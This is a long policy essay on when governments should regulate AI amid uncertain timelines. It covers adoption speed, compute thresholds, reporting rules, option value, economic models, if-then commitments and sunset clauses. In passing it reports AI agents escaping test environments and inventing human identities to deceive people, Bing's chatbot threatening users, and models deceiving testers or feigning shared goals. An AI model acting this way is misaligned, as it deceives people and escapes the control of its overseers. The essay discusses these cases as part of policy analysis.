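A single model can also matter before the public has it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Finance ministers and central bankers worried that the model could undermine the financial system. Industry of Anonymity, a newsletter, argued that the restriction added to the model's mystique. Officials had to consider the risk in the same month that Anthropic released the model, although their worry is not evidence of what it could do.

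On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By then, defenders had had a head start of about two months. Even the EU's AI Omnibus, the fastest of the laws compared earlier, took eight months.

AI has also caused trouble before deployment. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents by September in which AI agents escaped their test environments and acted on outside systems without permission. In one, during a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agents invented human identities to deceive people. If Narayanan and Kapoor were to count a test with internet access as deployment, which they could, then deployment can begin inside a laboratory, with no customers, and much of the time between development and harm disappears.

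### Which harms have to wait?

Slow adoption gives governments more time only for harms that require many people to use AI. AI cannot put millions out of work until many employers have reorganised around it, and courts or schools cannot depend on it until they have bought it. But a single group with a capable model could carry out a cyberattack, and a developer could lose control of a model inside its own laboratory before anyone else uses it.

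As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people would use a certain model to attempt a devastating attack, each with a 5% chance of success. At least one success is then almost certain. If only ten of them ever use the model, the chance is still 40%. A tenfold drop in adoption would cut job losses by roughly 90%, but the risk of at least one such attack by only about 60%. Attackers are also unlikely to be slow adopters, since they don't need a compliance department's approval.

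Slow adoption can make attacks more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, in email filters, better-secured software and checks on people who order biological materials. But organisations have to adopt those defences too, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe adoption as slow. They note that Google uses language models to find flaws in open-source software. Each flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

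Biological misuse is an intermediate case, because a single group could cause the harm but would need materials and laboratory skill as well as a model. Governments can intervene when the group tries to get them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. AI companions are a different exception, because they can affect society widely without any organisation changing how it works.

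### What each kind of harm makes urgent

| Harm | What has to happen first | What is urgent now |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Many employers reorganise work around AI | Frequent data on hiring by age and occupation, and a way to pay benefits quickly |
| Public bodies depend on unreliable AI | Agencies buy it and lose the staff who did the work | Contracts that let agencies inspect a system and stop using it |
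| Cyberattack | A few attackers get a capable model | Early access for defenders, and people to fix the flaws they find |
| Biological misuse | One group gets a capable model, materials and skill | Screening of orders for dangerous genetic material |
| Loss of control in a laboratory | One developer runs the model internally | Reports on internal use, outside audits and secure test environments |

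Governments can put off expensive responses to AI's effect on jobs, such as a new tax system or mass retraining, until they know which workers need help. They need to measure that effect now, because national totals can hide a gap like the one for young workers. They also need a payment system in place before a crisis, as American states learned in 2020 when they tried to pay the self-employed.

Early access to an AI model that finds software flaws helps a bank or a power company defend against cyberattacks only if the company has engineers to act on the findings. Many volunteers who maintain widely used software have no such staff. Paying for engineers to do this work would be worthwhile whether or not superhuman AI arrives by 2030.

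The two camps come closest to agreement on AI laboratories. Their joint statement calls for independent audits during training, government experts who can follow the industry, and protection for whistleblowers. It also warns that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. By September he was arguing that it is more important to regulate research processes with no human in them than models above some threshold of computing power.

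If regulators followed that advice, they would need different data. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor named the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric. A government could use it to anticipate effects on jobs, but a company could hand its entire research process to AI without changing the Census figure.

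## What goes wrong when governments act too early?

Some of AI's harms will appear only after years of adoption, so a government that regulates them now gives up the chance to learn more before it writes the rules. Even for harms that arrive sooner, a rushed rule can restrict the wrong thing, prove hard to repeal, and unintentionally strengthen companies or officials. The damage from a mistake depends heavily on the measure, since a ban can stop useful research, whereas a reporting rule only creates unnecessary paperwork.

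### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government could easily redirect a technology while it is new, but does not yet know enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, so many jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car. It thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, and even sensible rules about dust would have done nothing about exhaust fumes.

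The evidence dilemma is the same problem applied to AI, and it is worse because AI changes while researchers are still studying the previous version. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that late action may not work at all. For example, if a widely used automated trading tool has a flaw, regulators may need to step in before the harm has fully appeared.

People have long said that it is too early to regulate AI. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes Andrew McAfee, a writer on technology and the economy, calling it "way too early for explicit AI policy", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calling it "much too early to think about regulation". They had a point about detailed rules. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared only in 2017, so legislators in 2016 would have written rules for programs that played Go and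 sorted photographs. But policy also includes hiring experts and funding research, and governments that had started both in 2016 would have been better prepared for ChatGPT.

Collingridge's dilemma applies to rules as well as technologies. A new rule is easiest to change before companies and agencies have organised themselves around it, but at that stage nobody knows how well it works.

### Rules aimed at the wrong target

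Compute thresholds are the clearest example in AI so far. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. As Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026), neither rule counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions after training. Developers have since learned to greatly improve models by letting them reason at length or attempt a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

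The loophole is limited because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes, extra computing power at this stage eventually stops helping. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. The paper suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The EU also left itself room to correct mistakes, since the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate a model that falls below it.

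Laws can also define risk categories too broadly. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that label whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. One insurer might use AI to reject claims and another to read scanned forms, so the risk can vary more within a field than between fields. The EU partly addressed this problem by adding an exemption for narrow procedural tasks during the negotiations over the AI Act, and a faster process might have left it out.

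### Rules that outlast their reasons

In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would help criminals communicate in secret. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software give the government a way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

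Some of the damage lasted longer than the rules. To comply, software companies had deliberately weakened the encryption in products for foreign customers. In 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old, weak encryption.

An AI law could similarly discourage better human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against dividing decisions into those that are fully automated and those that are not. If a law counts AI as supervised only when a person approves each decision, companies have little reason to invent better ways to supervise it at scale.

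Lock-in is not inevitable, however. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, and the EU took less than nine months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. Neither rule created licence holders with a reason to defend it.

### Who gains power from early rules?

A rule that costs every company the same amount favours large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 50%. When the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018, websites cut back on outside technology suppliers and were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so Google's relative share grew. Much of the overall effect faded within the year. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did when it reserved SB 53's heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

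Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about nonproliferation measures such as licences and bans on downloadable models. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Licensing would also limit the deep access that safety research needs to the licensed companies' own researchers. These predictions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how much concentration licensing would add in a market where training costs already exclude most firms.

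Keeping dangerous models out of most hands would also require giving officials continuing authority over what companies release, which they could use for other purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that decision on February 27, 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The decision shows that a government may use its discretion against a single AI company, but it was not a safety rule, so it is weak evidence of how a licensing agency would behave.

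### Does attention to future AI neglect present harms?

Officials who spend a year preparing for superhuman AI cannot spend the same year on scams, fake intimate images or biased hiring software, all of which already hurt people. The EU can already enforce its duties for frontier models but has postponed those for hiring software. Much of that delay is due to late technical standards, so it is weak evidence of this trade-off.

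*Bridging the Gap* (2021) warns that rival camps in AI policy may lose legitimacy with policymakers if they fight over attention as though there were a fixed amount of it. Several measures serve both camps. A whistleblower law, for example, protects an employee who reports a discriminatory product or a model that has escaped its test environment. The objection that early action takes up policymakers' attention is stronger against a treaty that would occupy senior diplomats for years.

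### The case for resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also doubt that governments can find a compromise that suits both that case and superintelligence. Restricting access to powerful models might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, while releasing models openly would spread power but make a superintelligence harder to control.

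They also reject multiplying the chance of transformative AI by the harm a measure would prevent. Car insurers can estimate a probability from past accidents, and poker players can calculate one from the rules of the game, but AI risk has neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. A restriction might even increase the risk of catastrophe. These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but a government that rejects a cheap precaution is still acting as if the danger were small, even if it never estimates a probability.

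They instead prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out almost any restriction on AI until no reasonable person disputed the danger, by which time it could be too late.

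The 2026 essay, which the Knight Institute published, replies to Thompson's argument that AI's risks may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary the more it has three features:

- It responds to expected harm rather than demonstrated harm.
- It restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
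- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

By this standard, voluntary testing before release is only slightly extraordinary, and they call export controls on chips modest. A licensing requirement imposed by executive order would have all three features. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation would work even if governments accepted serious downsides. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it has been feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. They think AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that rivals can match frontier models within months. If Barnett's case for tracking chips is right, chips are such a bottleneck, at least for training new frontier models, though controlling them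 does little about capable models that anyone can already download.

If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use those months to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their operating systems, tested software automatically and paid outsiders who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do. To guard against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for genetic material, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls.

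Narayanan and Kapoor use the internet as their main example of resilience, but they acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. Governments may therefore have done too little during that period, which makes the internet a less comforting precedent.

Resilience also cannot help with a harm that nobody recovers from. The AI Futures Project objects to treating such risks as "speculative" and giving them low priority. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open model releases while staying ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But a government that changes its mind cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Open release therefore does poorly on their own test, which is that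 a policy should do no harm if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

### Resilience takes years too

Resilience requires action from far more people than a ban does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses strengthen their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and they blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures. They note that the federal government has not yet taken concrete action even where both camps agree, as on transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

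Funding for AI resilience has been small. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, several thousand times as much. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers other causes as well as AI resilience. Everyone benefits when a hospital or a power company is harder to attack, so no single organisation has enough reason to pay. There is also little evidence on which measures work against AI risks in particular.

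Defensive work is urgent because it has long lead times. If replacing a health system's vulnerable software takes longer than passing a reporting law, the government has to start on the software first. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they warn that governments that do not invest in resilience will end up taking extraordinary actions that are more onerous and less effective. Their opposition to rushed restrictions is compatible with building defences quickly.

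Governments can also make mistakes when they rush to build resilience, for example by buying defences that don't work. That wastes money, but it doesn't restrict anyone's freedom to build or use AI, and governments can correct it in the next budget.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" against it. California's Governor Newsom likewise called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 that year. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, counter that demanding too much evidence before acting can stop governments from ever getting that evidence.

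Regulators may lack evidence of AI risks partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on the causes. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing, because opponents can use such documents in court. If companies have no duty to record risks, regulators may wait for evidence that nobody has written down.

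A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth. Similarly, AI's record so far is weak evidence about the risks of much more capable systems.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

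Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them document risks. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they found that the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States had fully adopted one.

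Bommasani then moved closer to their position. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, citing tobacco as an example. They urged governments to make large developers disclose more about safety, encourage testing before release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Both groups now want rules that produce evidence, so they disagree mostly about licences and bans.

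*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests a way to divide the remaining cases. The paper accepts the evidence dilemma but rules out waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms. It defers some risks until more is known about the relevant abilities, on the grounds that AI does not usually improve in large, sudden jumps when its inputs grow steadily. But it also acknowledges that the overall pace of progress may accelerate. In that case, a government that planned to wait for clearer evidence might have only months to act on it.

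### Which objections apply to reporting rules?

| Cost of acting early | Reporting rules | Licences | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Some firms file needless reports, and some dangerous models go unreported | Officials hold up useful models and approve dangerous ones | Useful research stops, while developers may move to methods the ban does not cover |
| Lock-in | Weak, since few people profit from the forms | Strong, because the agency and licence holders defend the system | Varies, since many companies would press for repeal |
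| Advantage for large firms | Small if the law exempts small developers | Large, because licences keep out new competitors | Large if existing models stay legal and nobody may train better ones |
| Power for officials | Limited to demanding information | Officials decide who may build or sell | Officials must monitor computing power and research |
| Attention | Some staff time | A permanent agency | Years of diplomacy, if the ban is international |

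The objection about targets is the only serious one against reporting rules. Casper and colleagues defend using compute thresholds to decide which models must be reported, because a mistake only gives a company extra paperwork. That is true when a threshold catches a model by mistake, but it can also miss dangerous models. A regulator with reports on every large model could then wrongly conclude that it knew about everything dangerous. Ansari proposes keeping thresholds as a first screen and adding rules for how developers run their models.

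Reports are also useless if developers do not have to file them or regulators cannot understand them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the EU's incident-reporting requirement, and warns that events like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose. Too much information can also be a problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence American regulators receive through public comments, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies use the volume and complexity of their submissions to gain control over decisions. Regulators who require reports therefore need staff who can check them.

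Some companies fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators to go further. Legislators could overreact to one alarming incident, but several years of reports would also help them choose better what to license, or show them that licences were unnecessary.

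## How should a government act when it does not know the date?

A government can decide whether to adopt a measure now or later without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. It needs rough estimates of the likelihood of the danger in a given year, the time the measure takes to work, and the downsides of adopting it early. Simple arithmetic with these estimates shows that expecting the danger sooner can make some measures less urgent.

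### What does a two-year delay risk?

Suppose a measure takes *L* years to work, and the government could delay its decision by *w* years. If the danger arrives within *L* years, the measure is too late even if the government adopts it today. If the danger arrives after *L* + *w* years, the measure is ready in time despite the delay. Waiting matters only if the danger arrives between *L* and *L* + *w* years from now.

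Assume that the danger arrives at a constant rate of *h* per year. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is exp(−*ht*), which means 2.718 raised to the power −*ht*. The chance that it arrives when waiting matters is therefore:

exp(−*hL*) − exp(−*h*(*L* + *w*))

The government should act now if that chance, multiplied by the harm the measure would avert, exceeds the extra cost of acting early. The table shows this calculation for a two-year delay and two measures. One takes three years, like a fairly quick national law, and the other takes three months, like an order from an agency that already has the authority.

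| Rate *h* | Average wait for the danger | Chance that the delay matters, three-year measure | Chance that the delay matters, three-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 8% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 3 years 4 months | 18% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 year | 4% | 67% |

As timelines shorten, the case for the three-month measure gets stronger until the average wait falls to 11 months. The case for the three-year measure gets stronger only until the average wait falls to about four years, and then it weakens sharply. At a rate of 1, meaning an average wait of one year, there is a 95% chance that the danger arrives before the three-year measure works, whatever the government does. An official who comes to believe that the danger is one year away instead of three should push harder for the agency's order and less hard for the new law.

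In the earlier example with invented numbers, a reporting rule was worth adopting above a 2% chance and a halt above 40%. The reporting rule meets its threshold in all six cases in the table. The halt meets its threshold only if it could take effect within three months and the rate is at least 0.3, and at 0.3 it barely does. The earlier example used the whole chance of transformative AI by 2030, which can exaggerate the case for hurrying. At a rate of 0.3, the danger has a 78% chance of arriving within five years, but only an 18% chance of arriving in the two years when it matters whether a measure that takes three years to take effect was delayed.

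These figures are illustrative. They assume that the rate never changes, that the measure does nothing until it is ready and then works fully, that the government learns nothing while it waits, and that the harm happens once and is permanent. The last assumption matters most. If the harm continues year after year, as fraud does, a late measure still helps, and a two-year delay takes away up to two years of protection. For the three-year measure, the delay would add an average of about 0.4 years of exposure at the lowest rate, 1.4 at the middle rate and 2.0 at the highest. For continuing harms, shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for slow measures too. The collapse in the table applies to catastrophes that no later law could repair.

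A government that does not know which of two rates is right should calculate the result for each and average the results, not the rates. If it thinks 0.05 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that delaying the three-year measure matters is about 6%. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 13%, because it replaces two very different futures with a middle one that nobody expects.

### When is it worth waiting to learn more?

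The formula leaves out the main benefit of delay, which is information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone deciding whether to do something irreversible, such as developing wild land, should count losing the chance to decide later as a reason against it. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

For example, suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company release a downloadable model. The release has an even chance of bringing a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, so it is worth 10 on average. Now suppose a year of testing would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the gain to 90. The government could then allow the release only if the tests predicted a gain, which is worth 45 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 35 more than releasing the model immediately, even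 though releasing it immediately is better than never releasing it.

Waiting is better here because nobody can recall the model. If the company could withdraw it after a year with a loss of only 5, releasing it immediately would be worth 47.5, more than waiting.

The same arithmetic can count against regulation. If we replace the model with a licensing system that would be politically impossible to repeal, and keep the numbers the same, the government should wait a year before it passes the law. Both sides of the AI debate can use irreversibility as an argument against a step that cannot be undone. Supporters of restraint point out that dangerous models cannot be recalled. Opponents point out that agencies are hard to abolish, though legislatures have abolished some. If both are right, the government has to compare how bad each mistake would be and how long it would last.

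Waiting also has option value only if the government will learn something in time. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains the trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. Under realistic assumptions about the climate, studies typically find that the risk of irreversible damage outweighs the value of waiting.

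That finding doesn't necessarily apply to AI, because economists have far better data on the climate. But the evidence dilemma, in which AI changes quickly and people learn about its effects slowly, resembles the case for acting early. The parallel is weaker for job losses, which governments can measure as they happen.

### What do economic models recommend?

Several economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so society learns about the risk simply as time passes.

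In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. In one example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The damage would be one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that had adopted the technology would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

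There are two reasons for a better technology to spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a disaster would be worse. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. But if the damage is small compared with the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Companies left alone would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could correct this with a different tax for each industry, if it knew enough to set the right rates. If it didn't, it could let low-risk industries use the technology and make high-risk ones wait.

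The figures of 40 and 60 years are weak evidence about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, and they warn that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the model's inputs. The model works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, 4% in the example, so it cannot represent an intelligence explosion. It also covers restrictions only on the use of AI, not on its development.

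*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, society discovers harms only by using AI, and the more it uses AI, the more likely it is to notice them. The paper concludes that society should adopt AI quickly if it can also stop using it when harm appears.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society learns nothing from the first period, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 49%. A government that thought AI slightly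 more likely than not to be safe would therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it is.

If society cannot stop, Gans also finds a reason for caution, though a small amount of early adoption can still be justified by the information it provides. The two models therefore make different assumptions about where evidence comes from. For biased hiring software or a chatbot's effect on children, much of the evidence comes only from real use, as Gans assumes, and a government can often order a company to withdraw the product. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, laboratory tests can provide some of the evidence, and learning from real use could mean learning from an attack. A single limit on the speed of adoption for all AI would therefore be wrong for one of these cases.

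In a second paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This approach suits harms that a company can afford to pay for. But a company that owed a trillion dollars in damages would go bankrupt, and if humans went extinct, no one would be alive to sue.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) allows for learning both by expanding a technology and by waiting. Expansion may lock in something dangerous, and waiting delays the benefits. A regulator that does not know how a company learns, or what it wants, gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in a given time. This limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would not later want to abandon.

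A speed limit is attractive for AI because it does not depend on a date, but someone has to decide what to measure. If regulators capped the growth of computing power used in training, better algorithms could still speed up progress, and a cap in one country would not bind its rivals. Koh's result therefore supports the general idea of a speed limit more than any particular version of it.

Rules can also guarantee a level of safety or a date, but they can't easily guarantee both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies this choice when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A ceiling on risk makes developers take as long as they need to meet it, so the finishing date is uncertain, whereas a deadline leaves the level of risk uncertain. The paper also uses a distinction between risk that builds up over time and risk that comes with each advance. If most of the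 danger comes from advances, slowing down gives researchers time to prepare at little extra risk. If the world is already in danger from something AI could fix, such as a coming pandemic, slowing down also leaves people exposed to that danger for longer.

### Which measures are worth having on any timeline?

Some measures are worth taking whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2048. Clark calls these "no regret" actions. His examples are building up independent organisations that test AI, helping governments monitor AI's effect on the economy, investing in chip factories and power stations, and improving security at frontier developers.

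The third example shows that a measure can be safe to adopt on every timeline but not on every view of AI. Someone who thinks AI will be mostly beneficial would want more chips whenever it arrives. Barnett, who wants chip manufacturing to stay concentrated in a few places so that governments can control it, might regret a new factory no matter when AI arrives. Clark's company also needs chips and electricity. A government should therefore ask whether a measure would look sensible to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, as well as about when it will arrive.

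*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) builds a strategy from such measures. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if that becomes necessary. Governments would protect whistleblowers, bring in experts, set up secure ways for agencies to share information and require companies to report to regulators. According to the paper, the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

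The formula shows why preparation is valuable. At a rate of 0.3, a measure that takes three years has a 59% chance of being too late even if the government decides on it today. If officials have already written the rules and hired the staff, so that only three months of work remain, that chance falls to 7%. But the preparation takes most of the three years, so governments benefit only if they start well before they are sure they need the measure.

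Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on this, since even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. A small chance of a large benefit justifies a large budget, but not an unlimited one. People who can test frontier models are also scarce, and money alone can't quickly produce many more of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

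The more serious weakness is that preparation protects nobody until someone uses it. A government could collect good reports for years, learn that a company was about to train a dangerous model, and still lack the legal power or the will to stop it. Clark's doubt that such measures would be enough on very short timelines also applies to Winter and Bullock's list.

### Can a rule wait for a trigger?

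An if-then commitment is meant to close that gap by settling in advance what will happen if AI reaches a stated level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is AI that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model would give such a person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, the developer must make sure that determined users cannot get this advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

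People who disagree about timelines can support the same commitment. If they think dangerous AI is coming soon, they expect the safeguards to follow soon. Those who think it is much further off expect to pay for little more than testing until then. The commitment also gives developers a reason to build safeguards before they need them.

A good trigger is hard to test for. The most direct experiment would be to let novices try to make weapons, which is out of the question. Developers can instead give a model easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably not dangerous, but one that passes might not be dangerous either. Once models pass the easy tests, developers have to rely on slower and more expensive ones, when they have the least time. Karnofsky suggests acting when a model appears to be near the trigger, before there is proof that the model has crossed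 it. This gives more time to respond but also produces more false alarms.

The commitment can still fail if the response takes too long. Suppose a warning sign appears 12 months before the danger. If testers take two months to notice it, officials debate it for three, and the developer needs six to install safeguards, the response takes 11 months and is finished with a month left. If AI progress were twice as fast, the gap would shrink to six months and the same response would be five months late. So a commitment that worked in rehearsal could fail because AI progress sped up, which is what it was meant to guard against. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on the safeguards and the legal authority beforehand, and by letting officials impose temporary controls while they are still debating the warning sign.

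Officials may also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, or if it can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, but coding is only part of research and Anthropic is only one company. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this meets the first trigger, and those who disliked the consequences would have an easy excuse to say it doesn't.

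Fixed numbers also go out of date. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind DeepSeek-R1. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but a bill that counted only training costs might have missed the model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and accept that this gives power to officials voters cannot remove.

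Even a clear trigger may not lead anyone to act. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that, had people written such commitments in 2020, many would have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done such things, or come close, and companies have not paused. The essay concludes that they should pause now.

This history may also be evidence that people in 2020 would have chosen bad triggers. A model that deceives a tester in an artificial exercise may be much less dangerous than they imagined. Sarma and colleagues note that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed professional exams and beat tests designed to last for years. They conclude that governments should use such milestones to reassess the situation rather than promise automatic responses, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody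 can foresee.

Their objection is persuasive when a vague trigger leads to a drastic response, such as a national halt if AI "deceives" someone. It is less persuasive for narrow measures. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, leaving the model poorly secured would rarely be wise. A government could also make the first response procedural, requiring officials to reach a decision within 30 days of the trigger and publish their reasons.

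The triggers for policy should differ by type of harm. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what a model can do, even before its release, and basing help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. Karnofsky says that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harm that builds up from many small incidents.

Another problem with voluntary commitments is that companies can change them. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were not ready. By June 2026 the company said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause in 2024, for cases where a less careful rival is about to take the lead. Such a clause protects the careful company from falling behind, but releases it from its promise when competition is fiercest. Karnofsky concludes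 that the system will eventually need regulation and probably international agreement.

### Can a rule expire?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which limits the harm done if acting early turns out to be a mistake. If a mistaken rule does 10 units of harm a year and would otherwise stay in force for 20 years, a three-year sunset clause cuts the total from 200 units to 30. By the earlier test, a much smaller chance of danger would then justify the rule.

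The benefit of a sunset clause depends on legislators letting bad rules lapse. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Renewal can be the right decision, but it is also easy when an agency has built its work around a power. Britain's Coronavirus Act is more encouraging, since most of its temporary powers ended after two years as planned.

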